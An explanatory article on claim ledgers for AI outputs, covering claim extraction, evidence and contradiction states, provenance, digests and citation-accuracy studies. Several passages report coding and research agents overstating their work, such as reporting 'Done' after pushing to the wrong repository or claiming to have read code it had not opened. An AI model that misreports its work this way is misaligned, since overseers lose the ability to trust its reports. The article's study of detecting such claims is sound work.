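# Claim ledgers and claim-evidence interfaces for AI outputs

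## What a claim ledger records and the problem it addresses

A claim ledger is a lasting record of the separate statements, or claims, that an AI system makes in its outputs. Each claim has its own entry, which holds the evidence for and against it, the date or event after which someone has to check it again, and the history of changes to all of these. A claim-evidence interface shows that record to the person who has to rely on the output. Auditors, safety engineers and courts have long kept or demanded similar records. Most of the designs for AI outputs date from 2026 and respond largely to the volume of claims. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) points out that AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can draft claims faster than authors can check them.

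### The eip-verify case

A small software project called eip-verify ran into the problem while testing whether AI could identify where the code implements each requirement of the Ethereum protocol. (Ethereum is a public blockchain, and an EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a document that proposes a change to its rules.) *Confidence Debt*, an essay by lambpetros on what he learned from the project, describes two files from the same family of runs. One was a polished report that listed every requirement as properly mapped to code. The other was a row-level file of the mappings themselves, which was much more tedious to read because a reader had to open each path and decide whether the code there met the requirement.

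Spot checks of the rows showed that some of the report's mappings were wrong. They pointed to helper code that packs data into the right format, test fixtures (prepared inputs for tests), or code that passes requests between programs, none of which is protocol logic. The AI had found code related to the rule, and the report presented it as code that implements the rule.

The project scored 81 mappings and adjudicated 47 rows directly. In one tier of models, 13 of 15 directly adjudicated entries needed follow-up. The project also tracked eight contradictions and downgraded three of its public claims. These figures come from one practitioner's account of his own project, though he cites a fixed version of the scored rows, the scoring rubric, the list of contradictions and the evidence ledger, which is more than most such accounts offer. An entry that needed follow-up was not necessarily wrong.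 The case shows that a summary can diverge from its own evidence in this way, but 15 entries from one tier cannot establish how often that happens more widely.

The row-level file was also wrong, since it contained the bad mappings, but a reader could open a row, look at the code and see that the mapping was bad. The report gave readers nothing to inspect. Unfortunately, it was also the file that people would have forwarded, quoted in a funding update or pasted into a project's front page.

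The project made the repair after the fact, without changing the AI models. It ranked raw files above summaries, and summaries above the narrative text written for visitors. It listed and tracked contradictions that an author might otherwise have smoothed over in editing. It also kept a ledger of claims, and published a statement only after someone had checked it against the lower-level files that could overrule it.

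Confidence debt, the essay's term for the underlying condition, builds up when people trust an output before the evidence warrants it. The debt grows as people reuse the output. A claim loses the detail of its evidence when someone reduces it to a line in a summary, the summary loses its caveats when someone turns it into a score, and the score loses its conditions when someone uses it to argue for deployment. The person who finally has to approve the conclusion lacks the means to dispute it.

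lambpetros argues that a cautious model does not help if the workflow gives its summary more authority than its sources, and that even a reader who correctly weighs what is shown can go wrong, because the sources were compressed before they reached the screen. That seems right about eip-verify, though if the model had made no bad mappings, there would have been nothing to contradict.

### Three fields for every claim

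From the repair the essay draws a rule for promotion, the decision that a claim may be published, acted on or used as a premise for something else. No claim should be promoted without three things visible beside it:

- an evidence state, the recorded judgement of how far the evidence supports the claim;
- a contradiction state, the recorded judgement of whether any evidence conflicts with it and whether anyone has resolved the conflict;
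- an expiry condition, a date, change or event after which nobody may rely on the claim until someone has checked it again.

These fields are separate because they can vary independently. A claim may have both strong support and a serious unresolved objection, and averaging them into a single "confidence" score would obscure both. A claim may also have strong support and no known objection, but rely on evidence that is two years old. It is stale once its expiry condition has been met, although it may still be true.

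The essay leaves the form of the record open. In software, it might be a ledger with a list of contradictions. For scholarly answers, it might be an interface such as PaperTrail, which shows an answer's claims beside those of its source papers. In regulated settings, it might be a graph that links claims to assumptions and evidence. Other researchers have proposed measures of how auditable the result is. lambpetros acknowledges that the rule is a proposal, drawn from one project and from reading in neighbouring fields. It is the first of three "gates" in his scheme, and nobody has validated the three together in a working deployment.

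Some systems already keep part of such a record. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes an agent that forecasts events and keeps an evidence ledger. Each entry records a fact, the outcomes it makes more likely, the outcomes it makes less likely or rules out, the evidence's own date, a status of "active" or "superseded", and a note on the source. The agent may add entries but must not delete them, so when later evidence overrides an entry, the agent marks the old one as superseded. The ledger covers evidence on both sides fairly well but has no field for expiry. An entry stays active until contrary evidence turns up and the agent notices it. This may be good enough for a forecast with a closing date, but it is less suitable for a sentence in a security report that people will read for years.

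### What citations and logs leave out

Many AI systems already attach citations to their answers, and many organisations already log what their AI systems do, which raises the question of whether a ledger adds anything.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the sentence. The second kind is harder to spot. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, a report-writing agent released in February 2025, to 94% for Anthropic's Claude with search. Newer systems may do better. But a working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence of support, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of commercial research agents,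 warns that valid, relevant links can give readers a false sense of trust. The mappings in eip-verify were citations of this kind, since they pointed to real code in roughly the right area.

Even if every citation were accurate, the reader would have only a kind of evidence state, with no contradiction state or expiry condition. An author cites what supports a sentence. The format does not require the author to list a test that came out the other way, or to state when the cited page will stop being a good reason to believe the sentence.

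An accurate log may not settle a claim, because a log records events and a claim is an assertion about them. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow the automatic recording of events, a duty that begins to apply in December 2027. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim, and gives a constructed example. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log accurately shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log accurately shows that the email went out. However, the firm's policy requires an approved permission from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log, which is complete for the period, has none for this email. The claim is false, but nobody could learn this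 from the agent's log alone. Someone first has to write down the claim, the policy behind it and the records that would count for or against it. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, makes the same distinction in general terms, defining a claim as a structured assertion that rests on a mechanism and on assumptions, and that should include a statement of what it does not establish.

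There is some evidence that ordinary decision records omit the same things even where the law requires reasons. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict content must submit a statement of reasons to a public database. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, drew up ten questions that a decision record should answer and compared them with the database's format. The format had no place for the answers to four of them: why the matter was unsettled, what the resulting status depends on, whether a reader could re-derive the decision, and how to challenge it. The third and fourth bear on contestation. The second is close to an expiry condition, since a reader who does not know what a status depends on cannot tell when it has lapsed. Of 25 real statements from 25 platforms, only two touched on any of the four in their free text. The sample is small, and a language model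 graded the statements; Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder did. Still, it is hard to see a different reading of the statements producing a high count.

### Entailment, provenance and digests

Three older ideas appear in nearly every ledger design. An example about a fictional library helps explain them. In this example, an AI-written report contains the sentence "Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default".

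A text **entails** a claim when the claim must be true if the text is. Suppose the vendor's documentation for version 4.1 contains the sentence "Version 4.1 encrypts all stored data by default". This entails that version 4.1 encrypts stored customer records by default, since those records are stored data. It does not entail the sentence in the AI's report, which covers all of version 4, including 4.2. The documentation gives that wider claim some support, but the claim could still be false. Entailment also doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so an entailed claim can be false if the vendor is wrong about its own product.

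Judging such relations is difficult for machines as well as for people. Chen and colleagues had an agent assign a support relation to 2,335 pairs of claims and evidence from three fact-checking collections, without seeing the correct labels. The agent agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time, against 38.3% for the best method without an agent. Even with this improvement, a ledger that recorded the agent's judgements as final would have the wrong relation in roughly one entry in three.

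**Provenance** is a record of who or what made a thing, from what, and when. The usual vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or an idea. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

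W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger named Betty who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper article's chart of crime statistics. The chart's provenance record shows that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions, that a second activity drew the chart from the result, and that Derek was involved in both on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can use the record to find out which steps to examine and whom to ask, but she can't tell from it alone whether the chart is wrong.

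Under PROV, the fact that an activity used one entity and produced another does not imply that the second derived from the first. The standard gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, if an AI system opened forty pages while writing a report, a list of those pages doesn't show which page supports which sentence. PROV's core relations also have past-tense names because they describe what happened, not what may or will happen. A provenance record can therefore show that the documentation was for version 4.1 and when the AI retrieved it, but someone has to add the condition under which the claim will lapse.

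A **digest**, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A ledger that stores the digest of the vendor's documentation page lets a later reader check whether the page has changed since the digest was stored. *Assay* (2026), a design for software teams, ties each claim to digests of the code it is about, so a claim such as "the tests pass" goes stale when the code no longer matches. A matching digest shows only that the file is the same, so an unchanged page that was false when the ledger stored its digest will still match.

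### The Library X record

Here is the invented claim as a ledger entry, with a second claim that rests on it. Later sections will update this record.

| Field | Entry for claim C1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default" |
| Origin | A sentence in an AI-written report |
| Evidence for | E1: the vendor's documentation for version 4.1 |
| Evidence against | E2: a test of version 4.2, which found unencrypted temporary files |
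| Evidence state | Partly supported: E1 covers version 4.1 only |
| Contradiction state | Open: E2 conflicts with the claim, and nobody has resolved the conflict |
| Expiry condition | Any new release of Library X, or 180 days after the last check, whichever comes first |
| Claims that depend on it | C2: "The product built on Library X meets the storage requirement" |

In its ordinary form, the report would show the sentence with a working link to the vendor's documentation. A reader who followed the link would find an official statement supporting the claim and would have no reason to suspect that a test of the next version had found unencrypted files. Someone who read only C2 would be even less likely to suspect this, because C2 does not mention encryption.

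The entry does not show whether C1 is false. The temporary files may be a fault in 4.2 that 4.1 did not have, or the test may have run with unusual settings. The vendor may also never have counted temporary files as "stored data", in which case the documentation and the test could both be accurate and the disagreement would come from the AI's wording.

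## Splitting an AI output into claims that can be checked

Claim C1 in the Library X record was a single sentence from a report. Most AI outputs need more preparation, because a paragraph mixes facts with opinions, uses words such as "they" that depend on context, and often puts several facts in one sentence. A mistake at this stage affects every later field, and the ledger may end up holding good evidence for something the AI never wrote.

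### How Claimify extracts claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft research system that uses a language model to turn an answer into separate factual claims. It works in four stages:

1. Claimify splits the answer into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each as context.
2. It discards sentences with nothing to check and trims opinion from the rest. If a sentence describes a partnership as proof that collaboration matters, only the existence of the partnership survives.
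3. It looks for ambiguity and asks whether readers with the same context would probably agree on one reading. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing.
4. It splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. Any context it had to infer goes in brackets, so a checker can tell the system's additions from the original words.

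A Microsoft post about its Claimify system gives an example of a sentence the system declined to split into claims. The AI-written sentence, about floods in Libya, reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". The U.N. may have highlighted that need, or the AI may have added the point. Claimify could not determine which, so it dropped the whole sentence, including the clear part about illness. This happens with 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model.

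Refusing is sensible for a fact-checker, but a ledger that omits the sentence has a gap, because the reader still sees the sentence in the output. It would be better to keep an entry for it, marked as unresolved. C1 might need such an entry because it's unclear what "stored data" covers.

Claimify is weaker at detecting information missing from a sentence. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but it gives no date, and Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that the system may not flag the omission. It is hard to set an expiry condition for a claim whose time period is unknown.

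### Claimify against other extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson measured claim extraction in three ways. The first is the share of extracted claims that the source text entails. The second, coverage, is how well the claims include the checkable parts of a sentence and leave out the rest. The third tests for missing context. For example, the claim that the World Trade Organization "has supported trade barriers" will probably look false to a fact-checker because it omits that the original sentence was about barriers against members that broke their obligations. To test for this, they restored as much context as possible to each claim, searched the web for evidence on the claim with and without the added context, and compared the verdicts.

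They ran Claimify and three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same language model throughout for the results below.

| Extractor | Claims judged for entailment | Entailed | Coverage score (macro F1) | Acceptable result on missing context (Google search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
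| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify's main advantage is coverage, which matters because a claim that isn't extracted is never checked. VeriScore's claims are just as faithful to the source, but they captured only 56.1% of the checkable pieces, compared with 87.6% for Claimify. Much of the advantage comes from Claimify's selection stage. Without it, Claimify's coverage score fell to 54.4%.

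The extractors differ much less on missing context. Restoring the context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims with Google search and 12.5% with Bing. These figures add up the result types in which the verdicts with and without the context disagree. Some reversals may only mean that evidence for a longer, more specific claim is harder to find, but wording alone can still decide a fair number of verdicts. The whole comparison used one dataset, and the inventors of one of the extractors designed the test. A language model did most of the grading, and it disagreed with the researchers about entailment on five of 80 sampled claims.

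### When the parts and the whole disagree

Splitting a true sentence can produce false claims. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence that calls cars and trucks the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. The sentence refers to the two combined, so "cars are the largest source" and "trucks are the largest source" both misstate it.

The opposite error is more dangerous for a ledger, because every entry looks fine. Take an invented sentence: "The vendor fixed the temporary-file fault in Library X, and the encryption test then passed." An extractor might produce two claims:

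- The vendor fixed the temporary-file fault. The release notes of 12 May support this.
- The encryption test passed. A test log of 3 May supports this.

Both claims are true, but the sentence is false because the test passed nine days before the fix. The split removed the word "then", which gave the order of events. Adding a third claim, that the test passed on the repaired version, would have exposed the problem.

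Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness with 1,303 sets of summaries of books and television episodes. They rearranged true events to suggest a false story and measured how well automatic checkers could tell the accurate versions from the misleading ones. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each separately, scored 50.45, where guessing would score 50. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.23 when it judged the text as a whole. A newer model would probably judge whole texts better, but no model can recover the order of events from a list of facts that omits it.

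Splitting more finely does not solve this, and the process has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could eventually yield "California exists". *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy. Leaving a compound claim whole is also risky. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a model approving such claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

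Other recent checks of extraction are more reassuring, though small. *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring AI answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 hand-checked splits. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a similar tool for biomedical answers, split too finely in 12 of 50 sets of claims, which rarely caused errors. In three sets it invented a claim. Its later checking stage marked these claims as unsupported, which the paper counts as catching them. A ledger, however, would then attribute to the AI an unsupported claim it never made. Small average effects are also less reassuring to a reader who relies on one particular entry.

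*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs its extractor to copy even implausible claims word for word, because a paraphrase might correct an error before it can be checked. This conflicts with Claimify's practice of rewriting sentences so that they stand alone. A ledger can avoid the conflict by storing both the original sentence and the rewritten claim.

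### Claims about an agent's own work

An agent's final message also needs to be split into claims, but these are checked against a record of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

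One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed code change) that the user cared about was unchanged. To check "Done", someone has to use the user's request to expand it into a specific claim, such as "the requested pull request now contains the merged changes". The passing tests are evidence about the merged code, but not about where the agent pushed it. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version. A claim about an agent's work therefore has to name the object and version it concerns.

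An extractor should also keep sentences that seem only to describe procedure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 reported reading the full source code. It had opened 41 of 100 files and missed all four planted defects. If the ledger left out the claim about reading, reviewers could not tell from it how little the lack of a reported defect meant. Reviewers with limited time should probably start with claims of success. One part of *AgentSWE* (2026) checked final reports against development records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

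Yang and colleagues also built a detector that identifies the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the agent's records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same underlying model caught 59.71% when simply asked to find them. The detector also had a list of common patterns to look for, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from splitting the report into claims.

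### Stating what a claim does not establish

Brömme gives claims about agents a fixed structure with six fields. Here is his example, an approval by a human analyst, in slightly simplified form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Approval event ae-0042 |
| Property | Evidence of a recorded approval |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to its place in the sequence, and a digest lodged with an outside service |
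| Assumptions | The approver's signing key is valid, the logging path was active, and the role record and the policy version are available |
| Limitation | Does not by itself establish actual authorisation, wisdom or legal sufficiency |
| Threat scope | Someone later denying or altering the approval |

The limitation field blocks the inference a hurried reader is most likely to make. A reader can easily take "the analyst's approval is on record" to mean "the analyst had authority to approve this", but the signature proves only that the approval is on record. Brömme lists a typical limitation for each mechanism. A log entry, for instance, shows that an event passed through the logger, but not that the logger captured every relevant event. If an assumption listed in the assumptions field fails, the claim loses its support, whereas a limitation holds even when everything works. The model is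 conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it in a deployment or worked out how such claims combine or conflict.

### When the evaluation fails

Checkers also need to agree on what they are checking. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents claimed to have made. In three cases, nobody had modified the file after the announcement. One earlier "fail" verdict could not be reproduced, apparently because nobody had written down the test the original checker used.

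Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, proposes a specification that would prevent this. Its claims come from the evaluator and concern the agent's behaviour, so they are not extracts from the agent's own text. Each has seven parts:

c = (p, v, T, s, E, d, π)

Here p is a predicate, meaning a defined behaviour to test for, and v is the version of its definition. T is the set of conversation turns concerned, s is the claim's state, E is the evidence, d is the kind of decider (code, a language model or a person), and π is the provenance. The version matters because "hallucination" may mean figures that don't appear in the source documents in one tool and an answer that sounds made up in another. Changing a definition creates a new version, so old results keep their original meaning.

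Each predicate has an evidence contract, which lists what a decision must cite and what cannot count as proof. For example, one predicate is whether the agent acted on an instruction it should not have trusted. A decision on it must cite the untrusted instruction as context, along with a trace of something the agent did, such as a record of a tool call. The trace is required because the instruction alone shows only that someone tried to make the agent act.

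Each claim has one of seven states. Only "pass" and "fail" count towards the agent's score. "Not applicable" and "unresolved" are excluded, as are "evidence invalid", "evidence incomplete" and "evaluator error", which mean that the evaluation went wrong. In a worked example with a credit-underwriting agent, 93 of 243 claims passed, 14 failed and 49 had invalid evidence. A panel of language models had judged those 49. In 43 cases it relied only on quotations that appeared in no source for that turn, and in the other six it relied only on the user's own message. Counting the 49 as failures would have raised the agent's total from 14 to 63, and counting them as passes would have hidden the panel's mistakes. Bousetouane works for the company that maintains both the specification and the testing tool used in this example, so independent trials would be useful.

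### When a reworded claim is still the same claim

A ledger needs an identifier for each claim. A digest of the text is too sensitive, because moving a comma changes it. Similarity in meaning is too loose a test, since sentences that differ only in "version 4" and "version 4.1" score as very similar. EIO-Agents computes the identifier from the evaluation run, the predicate and its version, the turns, and the producer's own key. It leaves out the verdict and the evidence, so they can change while the claim remains the same. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) is stricter, binding the exact text of the claims together with their evidence and required tests. A candidate for publication with a different identity inherits no authority.

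Neither approach provides a way to tell whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim. Yang and colleagues merged repeated statements when they asserted the same thing about the same state of the work, and kept a link to every occurrence. *AtomEval* (2026), which evaluates attempts to fool fact-checkers by rewording claims, uses a more explicit test. It breaks the original claim into subject, relation, object and any qualifiers that affect its truth, then checks that the new wording preserves them all. A rewording of C1 that dropped "by default" would fail. A ledger would have to apply the test in both directions, because a rewording can preserve everything in the original and still add something.

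When the meaning does change, *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) creates a new claim and links it to the one it supersedes. Suppose an editor instead changes "version 4" to "version 4.1" in C1 and keeps the identifier. The vendor's documentation now entails C1, and the test of version 4.2 no longer conflicts with it. The edit is reasonable in itself, but C2, which says that the product meets the storage requirement, still depends on C1. If the product uses version 4.2, C2 has lost its support, even though its own entry hasn't changed.

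## Recording how far the evidence supports a claim

Once a claim has a stable wording and an identifier, a person, a language model or a smaller program trained for the task has to judge how well the evidence supports it. The verdict becomes the claim's evidence state. A one-word verdict is easy to store, but it depends on what evidence the judge saw, how the judge combined it and how strict the judge was, so a useful entry also has to record some of this information.

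### From evidence to a label

The judge starts with an evidence packet, which is the set of passages, test results and other items that bear on the claim. A badly assembled packet can make a sound claim look unsupported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that cutting every source off after a fixed length inflates the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold, since the supporting sentence may come later in the source. Other sources never reach the judge because they can't be opened. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that roughly 15% of the links in their audit of AI search tools led to a paywall or an unavailable page, and they left those sources out of any calculation that needed the full text. That is reasonable for a statistic, but a ledger should keep the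 source and mark it as unread, so that readers don't assume someone checked the page and found it irrelevant.

Next, the judge decides how each item relates to the claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, ask a language model to copy out every passage that fully or partly supports a sentence. A program checks that the passages appear in the input, and a further test checks whether together they entail the sentence. If the model keeps failing these checks, the procedure records "evaluation failed" rather than marking the claim as unsupported. The full procedure gave the same verdict as human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

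The judge then combines the items, and the result depends on the rule used. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compare a statement with each source separately and count it as unsupported if no single source supports it. A sentence that takes a date from one page and a figure from another would fail even if both pages were right. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the passages together. Neither rule helps much when one item supports the claim and another counts against it, so that conflict needs a separate field.

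Finally, the ledger should store the label with the passages it is based on, rather than summaries of them, which are much less reliable. In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the component that copies snippets from pages made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled cases, while the component that writes notes from the search results made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences. Giving the final writing agent raw snippets instead of notes and telling it to avoid uncited information raised the share of claims that their citations supported by about five percentage points.

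### What each set of labels loses

The simplest label is yes or no. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give an example in which a report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that calls it an infinite one. Under their instructions, the judge returns 0, as it would if the textbook did not mention the subject. The label therefore doesn't show whether the claim needs correcting, as in the first case, or needs a better source, as in the second.

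Chen and colleagues use four labels. "Supports" means that the evidence establishes the claim, "contradicts" means that it conflicts with the claim, and "missing evidence" means that it does not establish the claim. "Mixed evidence" covers packets that support one part of a claim and challenge another, and packets whose items conflict with each other. Claim C1 about Library X would probably count as mixed, since the documentation supports it for version 4.1 and the test of version 4.2 counts against it. A reader who saw only "mixed" could not tell whether the two items conflict or concern different versions. If nobody had run the test, C1 would fall under "missing evidence", along with claims for which nobody had found any evidence.

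Recording the scope of the support would help here. The checker in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, returns each finding with the scope that the evidence supports. For C1, "supported for version 4.1" is more informative than any of the four labels.

*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026), an audit of the agent system Praxa AI, uses a different scale. It classifies claims as verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established or rejected. One audited document reported that a method for condensing a long conversation had cut the input to the next call from 10,695 tokens (word fragments) to 600, a reduction of 94.39%. The arithmetic is correct, but the call that triggered the condensing also used input, and the reduction across both calls was 46.54%. Neither figure shows whether the method saved money overall,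 because other usage may be missing from the record, so the audit lists total cost savings as "not established".

The scale lets an auditor mark a calculation as verified even though nobody has rerun the experiment that produced its inputs. This is useful as long as the claim beside the label is explicitly about the calculation. If someone shortens the claim to "condensing cuts input by 94%", the word "verified" will mislead readers. The scale also reflects the progress of an investigation more than the state of the evidence. Creadore and Woakz stress that "not established" describes the limits of their audit and doesn't mean a capability is absent. C1 could reasonably get this label, and so could a claim that nobody had investigated.

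Many automatic judges produce a number instead. Goo and colleagues use one that gives each pair of claim and passage a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. On QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, supporting passages scored 0.54 on average and unsupporting ones 0.20. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the averages were 0.83 and 0.50. A score of about 0.5 was therefore typical of a supporting passage in QASA but of an unsupporting one in SciFact. The unsupporting passages in QASA came from elsewhere in the same paper and were easy to reject, while those in SciFact were on the right topic.

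Goo and colleagues propose a way to choose a cut-off for such scores. Take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and decide what share α of bad citations you are willing to miss. The cut-off is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 examples and α at 10%, k is 24, so the judge flags anything that scores no higher than the 24th-lowest example. If new bad citations resemble the examples, a new one is equally likely to fall into any of the 26 gaps around the 25 scores, and 24 of those gaps lead to a flag. That gives a catch rate of about 92%, which is also what the researchers measured at this sample size.

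However, the method depends heavily on how closely the examples used to set the cut-off resemble the citations being checked. A cut-off set on QASA to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37% of those in SciFact. Resetting it with examples from the new setting restored the guarantee but also sent more good citations to review. A ledger that stores a score should therefore also record the cut-off and the examples used to set it.

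### Quotation, paraphrase and inference

All of these labels record only how much support a claim has. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose recording the kind of support as well. They gave four commercial AI systems a paragraph stating that a fictional company, Acme, had reached total revenue of $847.2 million in one quarter, and asked for its revenue in that quarter. A yes-or-no check would pass all four answers, but the systems used the source in different ways. One repeated the figure, another quoted the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth answered that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that revenue and total revenue are the same.

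Their proposed list includes direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on additional assumptions. If the source says that the cat sat on the mat, a reader can deduce that the cat is able to sit. Concluding that an animal sat on the mat requires the background assumption that cats are animals. Answering "Is Acme doing well?" requires even more, because the reader has to decide what "doing well" means and which figures count.

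The distinction should help a reader decide where to spend time. A program can check a quotation by searching the source for its words, and recent models are good at supplying quotations that pass. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the share of models' clinical claims that came with a quotation passing a word-for-word check. Under its most generous rule for matching quotations to claims, the share was 63.2% for GPT-4.1 mini, 98.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The check shows only that a quotation exists, and a genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim.

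Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built or tested their taxonomy, and they identify a potentially serious problem. Almost any inference can be described as relying on an unstated premise, so the category for assumptions could take in cases meant for the others. They want the smallest set of categories that annotators can apply consistently and readers find useful. A ledger might need only three to begin with, for claims that are quoted from the source, paraphrased from it, or inferred.

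### How often research agents' citations support their claims

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools in August 2025. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, as judged by a language model. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are also marked in the support grid.

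In their illustration, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The support grid contains ten marks, so the answer missed six citations it could have made. One of its six relevant statements has no support from any listed source. Keeping both grids lets a reader distinguish a claim that cites the wrong page from a claim that no page supports. Changing the link can fix only the first kind.

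| Research agent | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. The averages imply about three accurate citations per report but far fewer than one supported relevant statement, which would require most of the accurate citations to be attached to statements the audit counted as irrelevant. The language model's judgements of support correlated with human judgements at only 0.62 on 100 checks. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the middle three systems, though the gap between GPT-5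 and the rest on unsupported statements is large.

Newer measurements do not show a clear improvement. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Among the leading commercial models, more than 80% of citations led to a relevant page, but the share that passed a fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. More searching lowered this share. GPT-5.4 fell from 78.6% with two tool calls to 16.7% with 150, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites another benchmark, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

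The low scores probably overstate the problem somewhat. *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer did not mean it to cover. A failed citation also doesn't make a claim false. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the agent that assembles them. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations and reliance on uncited material.

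### Why the entry should name the judge

Much of the variation between these studies may come from the judges. Goo and colleagues used five automatic judges to check the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and the strictest judge's figure was three to six times the most lenient judge's. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest judge recognised only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported, so many of its flags were probably false alarms.

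The judges also flagged different citations. On 300 cited sentences, three of them mostly agreed about which citations were sound, but when one judge flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. Two ledgers with the same error rate could therefore mark largely different claims for review.

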